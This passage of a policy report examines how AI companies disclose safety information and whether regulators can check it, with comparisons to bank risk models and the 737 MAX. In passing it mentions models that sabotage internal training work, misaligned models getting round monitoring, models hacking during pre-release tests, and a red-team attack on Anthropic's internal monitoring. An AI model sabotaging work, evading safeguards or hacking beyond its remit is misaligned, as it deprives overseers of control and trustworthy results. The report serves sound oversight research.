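For 64% of the material changes, the company's account of its revision didn't explain what had happened to the commitment. In about half of these cases, the company named only the general type of commitment that changed. It didn't mention the rest, which made up 30% of all material changes, at all. These figures cover only eight of the pairs, because xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

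Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as twice the pace of 2020–2024. A later version of the threshold dropped both the number and the dates. The company described its capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On its own, this figure is misleading because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted any change that both weakened and strengthened a commitment as a weakening. The companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings to readers, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

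AI models did much of the coding for this study and all the reliability checks, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with him about whether companies had announced a change fully or only in part, but agreed much more about which changes companies hadn't mentioned at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%.

No published study appears to have graded the first documents that companies produced under SB 53, and outsiders can't grade the confidential ones. Zhu's work comes closest. He found that companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in those completed after, but he had far too few revisions to tell whether the law made a difference.

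SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its framework, but not to list them. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that closely follows the law's wording, and that framework's changelog describes four versions. The company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Publishing a marked-up copy that shows all the edits would achieve most of this with very little extra work. Anthropic has done so for five of the seven revisions of its main framework, but not for the largest.

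### What do companies disclose about their models?

Frameworks describe plans, so readers also need to know how much companies disclose about the models they have built. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclosed about how they made their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The researchers asked the companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for the six that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI.

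The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. This may be partly because the researchers changed many of the questions and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. Its models aren't necessarily safer, because the index also covers topics such as training data sources and the energy used in training.

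Companies usually published their test results but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers couldn't tell how much the scores reflected memorized answers.

### What would a complete report of a biology test contain?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a proposed checklist of 28 criteria for reporting how models perform on sets of chemical and biological questions. It does not cover experiments with human volunteers or attempts to break safeguards.

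Suppose a company reports that its model scored 60% on a virology test. To satisfy the checklist, the company would have to explain which threat the test concerns and what score would show that the model was, or wasn't, dangerous. It would give the number and type of questions, an example, and the marking method. It would also state which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, how hard the testers tried to get its best performance, and how much the score varied between runs. The company would compare the model with human experts or explain why it hadn't. It would also explain how it got from the score to its conclusion, what would have proved the conclusion wrong, and whether anyone had disagreed.

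In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three discussed the differences. The companies could object before the scores became final. The reports came out before the checklist, so the companies couldn't have written them to satisfy it.

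Eight of 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met. The share was lower for each individual test. Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-documented test, and Google DeepMind's met five of 19 for its own. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another.

Some of the missing details would have changed how a reader understood the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggests that o3 was no better. But OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI mentioned the format but did not say that it might hide a difference between the models.

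Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on three more. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors Gemini. Even so, officials can learn much more from a comparison with experts than from one with earlier models.

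None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. For example, none gave sample questions, fully described how testers elicited the model's best performance, or said what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. A company that doesn't specify such a result in advance can explain away a bad score after seeing it. The 2026 system cards may do better on some of these criteria.

### What do the reports leave out about internal use?

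Public reports are least complete about the models that companies use internally. Companies publish a system card when they release a model, but their staff may have been using the model for months by then. During those months, the model may have written code for training the next model, produced training data or tested other models. If it did this work badly, or sabotaged it, it could pass on its faults to later models.

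SB 53 and the European Code both require some information about internal use, but neither specifies in detail what a company must disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions in four categories. The list also covers publicly available models if the company uses them for sensitive work internally.

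| Category | What a company would disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their scores on tests of AI research; their share of the computing power used to run models | Early warning of a jump in dangerous abilities or in the automation of AI research | Reveals strategy and unreleased models; rivals may speed up |
| Usage | The tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work on training systems experts review | Shows how much damage a mistake could do | Reveals working methods; may bring bad publicity |
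| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; how hard the company tried to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Lets outsiders judge the safeguards and find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, get round the safeguards |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; planned responses to alarming behaviour | Shows whether the company controls its own staff and models | Exposes weak procedures; a rival's weaker rules can become an excuse |

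Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with four questions that they think would place little burden on companies. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them? How do the capabilities of its internal and public models differ? What safeguards does it use? What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how? The last question may be the most useful, because the answer includes a number that a regulator could compare between quarters and check against the company's records.

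They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They think companies can manage most of the risks of disclosure by publishing summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, a company could publicly explain how it trains models to behave well, which reveals few weaknesses, but share how it catches models that misbehave only in confidence. It could also wait before revealing that a new model exists.

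Companies may search less thoroughly for problems if they must report every one they find, and this risk is harder to manage. Keeping reports confidential reduces it because the company avoids bad publicity, but a regulator could still penalise the company for what it reports. Requiring companies to list the tests they ran as well as the problems they found would partly help, because the report would then show whether a company had cut back on testing.

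Charnock and colleagues also argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that someone could later use against them. This seems too optimistic. The record can hurt the company only if someone discovers the truth, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check a report on internal use without access to the models and the systems around them. They describe one case where such access helped, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

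### When should companies keep information secret?

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A detailed question about turning a virus into a weapon, or its correct answer, could teach the reader something about how to do it. A description of how a company detects thieves would help them avoid detection. A company that reveals how it divides its computing power gives its rivals useful information.

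But these reasons don't explain most of what Reed and colleagues found missing. The number of questions in a test, the experts' scores and the range of results over several runs wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Example questions and detailed prompting methods are more sensitive, but a company can often publish even these with the dangerous parts removed. Under STREAM, a company can also get credit for a detail it withholds for security reasons if an outsider confirms that the detail exists.

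Under SB 53, companies decide what to redact from their public documents. They have to keep the redacted text, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains, but they don't have to send the full document to the state. No one outside the company may ever read a redacted passage unless the Attorney General investigates. In the European Union, companies that have signed the Code give the AI Office the full text. The law firm ZwillGen warns companies that excessive redaction may make their disclosures less effective.

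The state receives companies' quarterly summaries on internal use, but SB 53 exempts them from public-records law. The best argument for the exemption is that it encourages candour. If companies expected the summaries to become public, their lawyers would remove anything revealing, and officials would learn less.

When a company gives its results to an official only in a confidential summary, nobody else can correct the official's mistakes. Because OpenAI published its virology result, SecureBio could show what the result had missed. If the result had appeared only in a confidential summary, an official with no training in virology might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1. Companies also lose the chance to learn from each other. Each of the three reports that Reed and colleagues studied contained useful details that the other two lacked.

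Secrecy weakens enforcement too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find out whether companies comply. Journalists can't compare a summary they have never seen with what a company does, so the state would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

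California could keep the details confidential and still publish more than it does now. It could list which of the four starting questions each company answered in its latest summary. The list would reveal no trade secrets or security weaknesses, and journalists could ask the companies about the questions they didn't answer.

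## Do regulators have the staff, access and powers to check the reports?

A regulator that suspects a company's confidential summary is wrong needs to be able to test the safeguards itself. To test the virus filter in the earlier example, it needs staff who know how to attack a filter, access to the model and the test logs, and computing power to run the attacks. It also needs secure storage for the model's answers, in case one is a usable recipe. Finally, it needs the legal power to demand what the company won't hand over and to stop sales if the filter fails, and enough independence to use that power against a company with allies in government.

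Staff, access and powers together make up regulatory capacity, and none of the public bodies in the table below has all three. The European Union's AI Office has strong powers but a small team. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a much larger team but no power over companies. The American federal body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models but receives none of the reports that the state laws require.

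The European staff figures come from *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the British staff figures and both bodies' starting budgets. CAISSI's yearly budget comes from *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026), and the information about its loan comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

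| | EU AI Office | CAISSI (US federal) | California, New York and Illinois | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 38 in the safety unit, out of 145 in the whole office (July 2026) | Less than a third of AISI's total staff (July 2026) | California's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and technologists (November 2025) | About 90, out of 250 (August 2025) |
| Money and computing power | €46.5 million to start with | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years (2026) | California's law provides for a public computing cluster, but not specifically for checking reports | £100 million to start with; roughly $80–90 million a year (2026) |
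| Access | Compulsory since 2 August 2026 | Voluntary | Documents that the laws require | Voluntary |
| Handling of secrets | Receives unredacted frameworks | Government body with voluntary access to models | Confidential summaries, exempt from public-records law | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Power to compel and stop | Can demand information, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines | None | Attorneys General can sue for penalties | None |
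| Independence | Part of the European Commission, which also promotes AI | Informally reports to a White House office (November 2026) | State agencies and elected Attorneys General | Part of the government; relies on companies' goodwill |

Computing power and secrecy are less of an obstacle for routine tests, because officials can send test questions to a model running on the company's servers. They then need neither a large computing cluster nor a copy of the weights that someone could steal. But the company may be able to see the questions and train its next model on them, so officials need to protect the questions. Studying the model's internal activity takes deeper access. Officials must either trust tools that the company provides or hold a copy of the model, which makes them a target for thieves.

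### What can the EU's AI Office demand?

The AI Office can first ask a model's provider for documents and, if the answers are insufficient, test the model itself (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, Associated Press, 2026). If it has serious, well-founded suspicions of a systemic risk, it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that refuses to provide information or access (tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). In principle, these powers could get a reviewer most of what the system cards leave out, such as transcripts of failed tests and the scoring code.

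The AI Office first used its powers in August 2026, when it sent two sets of requests for information. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that providers whose models pose systemic risks got extra questions about their safety duties.

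The companies probably had little choice but to answer, although the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to providers of general-purpose models as legally binding, and a refusal can bring a fine. For some other AI systems under the Act, companies may decline to answer a simple request, but they risk a fine if they answer and mislead the AI Office.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about hacking by their models during tests before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*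 (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

The power to compel has already been useful, because an office without it would have had only the first set of documents. But the company also writes the answer to a formal request, so the AI Office has to check that too.

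The AI Office's powers may also be weakest before a model is released. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the hacking incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One reason is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If the narrow reading is right, the AI Office could demand a report on how a company tests its models but might struggle to penalise the company for an accident during those tests.

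The AI Office can learn things that companies would rather not report. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the office's whistleblower tool, which lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff send reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. In the earlier example, the contract biologists could use it to report that they had been given two afternoons instead of two weeks. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel, and they may notice faults that the provider's own tests missed.

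### Does the AI Office have enough experts?

In 2026, the AI Office's safety unit had a few dozen people to cover all the advanced models on the European market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 people, tportal 37 and Soares 38. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The small differences may come from different dates or ways of counting.

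Another 34 people work on regulation and compliance. The AI Office's four other units do work such as promoting AI in robotics, health and the life sciences, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. So only some of its 145 staff can check a safety report.

The EU's AI Office has had difficulty recruiting. In 2025 Transformer found it advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office is under pressure to balance nationalities across member states. Hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

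The AI Office has since filled its main gaps. In January 2026 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse to lead the safety unit. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of European telecoms policy, but tportal notes that he has not worked directly on AI safety. Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, became Lead Scientific Adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These experts could help in fields where the unit has few specialists, but because they have other jobs, they can't replace permanent staff who read logs every week.

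The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. The Associated Press described this expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Critics want many more staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units, which now have 72 between them. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks asked in an open letter for 160 enforcement staff by 2030.

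Even with more staff, regulators would find it politically difficult to penalise American companies. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also handles trade with the United States, so commissioners may have reasons unrelated to safety for not acting against a company.

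### What can American authorities check?

CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. It tests models under voluntary agreements. But Transformer reported in July 2026 that neither the AI companies nor other federal agencies were legally required to heed its findings.

In 2026 the federal government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which showed that it could restrict a model. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, these tests had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. So the officials who could stop a model had expert testers available but did not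 have to listen to them.

The centre's independence has also weakened. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned a few months later, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, so outsiders could no longer check the assessments for mistakes.

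In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. CAISSI had little influence on the Mythos decision, and supporters of this arrangement reasonably argue that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. But its staff may find it harder to report bad news about a company that the president supports, and without published assessments, nobody outside would know.

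CAISI's budget of $10 million a year hasn't grown since fiscal 2024, and it has to pay for both staff and computing power. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would double the budget, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre to another department. The Department of Energy is one candidate, partly because it already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

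State laws require companies to send safety reports to state offices, but not to let officials test a model. The Attorneys General can demand records when they investigate a possible violation, but they need a reason to start investigating. A skilled reader can sometimes find one in the documents, for example if a summary contradicts the previous quarter's or names a test without giving its result.

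California has begun looking for staff who can check the reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, has recruited at least one researcher who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues). That report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. New York is setting up its office within the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers but will need its own AI specialists.

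### What does a well-staffed evaluator find?

AISI is an example of what a government can do with more money and people. The Associated Press reports that AISI's budget is about eight times CAISSI's, while Transformer, which counts part of CAISSI's loan, puts it at almost six times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year. AISI can pay above normal civil-service salaries and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, so it has avoided two of the AI Office's main difficulties.

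OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. The companies had presumably missed them. If so, an official who read only the companies' own test results could not have discovered them. Finding them required people who could attack the models.

Neither card lists a vulnerability found by CAISI. This omission is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since it may have shared its findings confidentially with the companies or other agencies. The omission does suggest that AISI has had more success getting its results into the documents that customers and other regulators see.

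Britain's approach depends on companies' consent. A company can limit what AISI tests or stop working with it, and AISI can't order the company to fix the problems it finds. Companies may cooperate partly because AISI gives them free expert help and can't fine them. If Britain let AISI fine companies, they might volunteer less information. But voluntary access is most likely to fail when a company has something serious to hide, which is when a regulator most needs access.

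### Is a small team enough if the law covers few companies?

The most common reply to complaints about staffing is that a few dozen good people can supervise the few companies that build frontier models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI makes a version of this argument. She told Soares that about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement, so they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

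A rough calculation for the AI Office shows how far this could work. Apart from the staff figure, every number in it is an assumption:

- Twelve companies are covered, the same as the number that published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit.
- Each company files four Model Reports a year, which makes 48. This is probably too many for the smaller companies and too few for Anthropic, which released at least four models between June and September 2026.
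- Reading a report closely and comparing it with earlier ones takes two reviewer-weeks, meaning two weeks of one person's work.
- A full check takes 30 reviewer-weeks. Four groups of three people spend two weeks each on biology, hacking, AI research and misaligned behaviour, while three others examine training data and version records and interview staff. METR had about the same time, ten business days, for its tests of Opus 5.5, which covered much less.
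- The safety unit has 40 people, each working 44 weeks a year, and they spend half their time on reviews. The rest goes on guidance, incidents, meetings and management. This leaves 40 × 44 × 0.5 = 880 reviewer-weeks.

| What the unit does | Reviewer-weeks a year | Share of available time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 48 reports | 48 × 2 = 96 | 11% |
| Fully checks 10 reports and reads the other 38 | 10 × 30 + 38 × 2 = 376 | 43% |
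| Fully checks all 48 reports | 48 × 30 = 1,440 | 164% |

On these assumptions, a small team can read every report and fully check the most important models, as the reply says. Fully checking all 48 reports would take about 65 reviewers. AISI, which had about 90 technical staff in 2025, could do that if it had the legal access, but the AI Office could fully check only about 29.

Reviewers need expertise in the subject they are checking. If a full check needs three biologists for two weeks, ten checks a year would need about three biologists, and 48 would need 13. A unit whose technical staff come mainly from cybersecurity could have enough people in total but too few who can tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

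Reports also don't arrive evenly through the year. A full check takes 15 people two weeks, and the unit has the equivalent of 20 people for reviews, so it can do only one at a time. In September 2026 Anthropic released two models three weeks apart. If a rival had released a model in the same fortnight as either one, the unit would have had to skip one check or finish it after customers had started using the model. The European Code doesn't require a company to wait for the AI Office to finish checking its Model Report before releasing the model.

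A dispute with a single company would use up much of the remaining time. An investigation that occupied ten people for half a year would take 220 reviewer-weeks, a quarter of the total. The unit could still complete ten full checks that year, but not a second and third investigation as well. This is the best argument for the extra posts, since a regulator without the staff to investigate several companies may hesitate to start with one.

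If companies release twice as many models, or if longer, more complicated tasks double the time each check takes, a full check of every report would need about 131 reviewers instead of 65, and about 262 if both happen. The think tanks' request for 160 enforcement staff looks high for today's reviews alone, but more reasonable once it also has to cover lawyers, investigations and a few years of growth.

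For now, selective checking seems sensible as long as companies can't predict the selection. The AI Office could check the most capable models every year and pick a few others at random, so that no company could count on having only its paperwork reviewed. It should also spread its checks across different risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against following the headlines and focusing only on hacking and loss of control (Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*).

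The same calculation gives a different answer for the states. If eight large developers each send California four summaries a year on internal use, and an official needs a week for each summary, the work takes 32 weeks. Two people working half-time could do it, so California needs only a very small team to read all its filings. But hiring more officials wouldn't help the state find out whether a filter works if the company doesn't have to let them test it.

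## What happened when other regulators relied on companies' own risk assessments?

Regulators in other industries have relied on companies' own risk assessments for decades, often with far more access than California has. German bank supervisors could examine the models that banks used to estimate their risks, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse to certify an aircraft. Some of the assessments were still badly wrong. Researchers have measured the banks' errors by comparing the estimates with what happened later.

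### Why did banks underestimate the risk of their own loans?

Banks borrow most of the money they lend, for example from depositors. The rest is capital, which belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Banks tend to hold too little capital because deposit insurance and government rescues cover part of the cost if they fail. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

The Basel agreements set the international standards for this minimum. The first, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad groups and fixed the capital required for each. A loan to a risky company required as much capital as a loan to a solid one and paid more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer the risky company. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, tried to correct this by letting banks estimate each borrower's risk with their own models. The most important estimate is the probability of default, the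 chance that the borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate reduces the capital a bank needs, so underestimating the risk saves it money immediately, while any losses come later.

German supervisors examined each of these models before a bank could use it to set capital, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. The bank then had to test the model every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't match actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors had a great deal to check.

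In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether the incentive affected the estimates. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 large ones chose to use their own models. These banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model. In the meantime, they estimated the probability of default for all their corporate loans, but only the estimates for loans already in the new system affected their capital requirements.

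As a result, a company could have loans from two banks, only one of which could reduce its required capital by giving a low estimate. Both banks were estimating the same company's chance of defaulting within a year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. If the bank whose capital didn't depend on its estimate put the chance of default at 1%, the other would typically have put it between 0.71% and 0.78%. For a typical loan, this reduced the required capital by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%.

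The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. If supervisors had used the actual rates instead, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The same banks' estimates for loans not yet moved to the new system did not show this bias.

Honest mistakes don't explain this pattern well. Banks started with the models that had the most data behind them, so the approved models should have been the more accurate ones. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. In a 2015 draft by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, interest rates averaged 8.9% for loans in the new system and 7.7% for the others. This suggests the banks knew about the extra risk when they set the rates. The underestimates were also largest where they saved the most capital, which was on loans to companies that already looked safe and at banks short of capital.

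Still, Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, and a supervisor looking for someone lowering the numbers by hand might have found nobody. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new system, the estimate for that loan did not change significantly. But estimates fell further short of actual defaults for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 percentage point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for a good score.

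The bias was smaller for companies that had a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were more careful there because supervisors could compare the banks' risk estimates with the agency's rating. This is weak evidence, since only 0.1% of the companies had a rating, but the explanation is plausible.

### When were banks' risk estimates least reliable?

Loans take years to go bad, but a bank can find out within a day whether it underestimated the risk of its trading in shares, bonds and currencies. Each bank reports a "value at risk", a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A larger loss is called a breach. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should have 0.63 breaches a quarter on average.

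*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) shows that 16 large American, Canadian and European banks breached their risk estimates far more often during the financial crisis than before or after it. From 2007 to 2009, they did so an average of 1.52 times a quarter, almost two and a half times the expected rate, compared with 0.09 times before 2007 and 0.15 times after 2009. The average for the whole period from 2002 to 2013 is misleading because, at 0.54, it was below the expected rate despite the breaches during the crisis.

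The crisis was unexpected, so this increase alone doesn't show that banks were understating their risks. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was lower by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the average. Bigger risks can't explain this, because a bank taking them should also report a higher value at risk. More likely, banks chose more optimistic assumptions when new capital was hardest to raise.

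Another possibility is that badly prepared banks both lost capital and had poor models. To test this, Begley and colleagues looked at how regulators punish breaches. A bank with four or fewer breaches in a year faces no penalty, while a bank with five or more must hold extra capital and gets closer scrutiny. A bank that has just crossed this line already faces much of the penalty, so it has less reason to be careful. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some of that difference may still reflect worse models, but the pattern fits these incentives well.

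Counting breaches is one of the best checks any regulator has on a company's own risk estimate, but it still misses many bad estimates. Suppose a bank breaches its estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as it should. If breaches on different days are independent, the bank has a 44% chance of having four or fewer in a year of 250 trading days and avoiding a penalty. A bank with perfectly accurate estimates has an 11% chance of having more than four and being penalized.

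These studies show that banks' risk estimates tended to err in the direction that saved them money, even when supervisors had approved the models. They don't show that the old system was better overall. Behn and colleagues didn't weigh the missing capital against the reform's benefits, such as more lending to safe companies.

### What did the FAA not know about the 737 MAX?

The FAA lets some aircraft manufacturers do part of the certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, employees approved by the FAA checked whether parts of the company's own designs met federal safety rules. For the 737 MAX, Boeing both wrote the safety assessments and employed many of the people who reviewed its work for the FAA.

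The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 one flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it. In its review, the FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands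 and the amount of control given to MCAS among the safety issues.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that one reason was that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to point out significant changes. Boeing did not present MCAS as one of them, so the FAA did not focus on it. An engineer who knew that one faulty sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly would probably have asked what happened if that sensor failed.

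This was easier to miss because the MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in old models. An official who focuses on the differences between an old aircraft and a new one depends heavily on getting a complete list of them.

Boeing's own managers may not have understood the danger either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Its report also describes a plan to downplay the system, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the main causes the report identified. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the inspector general's findings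 about the FAA support similar conclusions.

The FAA also had too few people. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. That is slightly more than the EU AI Office's safety unit has. Engineers in the FAA office had to divide their time between certifying aircraft and supervising the Boeing staff who worked on the FAA's behalf.

Those Boeing staff answered to the FAA for their findings but depended on Boeing for their careers. The inspector general concluded that the arrangement did not make them independent enough. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that interference with their work "remains a concern". Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing also agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA alleged, among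 other things, that the company had put undue pressure on these staff.

Even the government's own testing was not entirely independent. After the crashes, the FAA used simulators to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. So an auditor who checked only whether they had followed it could have given the 737 MAX a good report. Illinois's audit of AI companies will have a similar limit because it covers only compliance.

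The 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail. The FAA had the legal power to demand more information about MCAS and to withhold the certificate, but it didn't know that it needed to. The case doesn't prove that delegation always fails. The inspector general also credits the FAA with a historically excellent safety record, and no regulator could employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft.

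### Can a company argue that its own system is safe?

Banks reported numbers, and Boeing certified that it had met detailed rules. A third approach is to require a company to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use.

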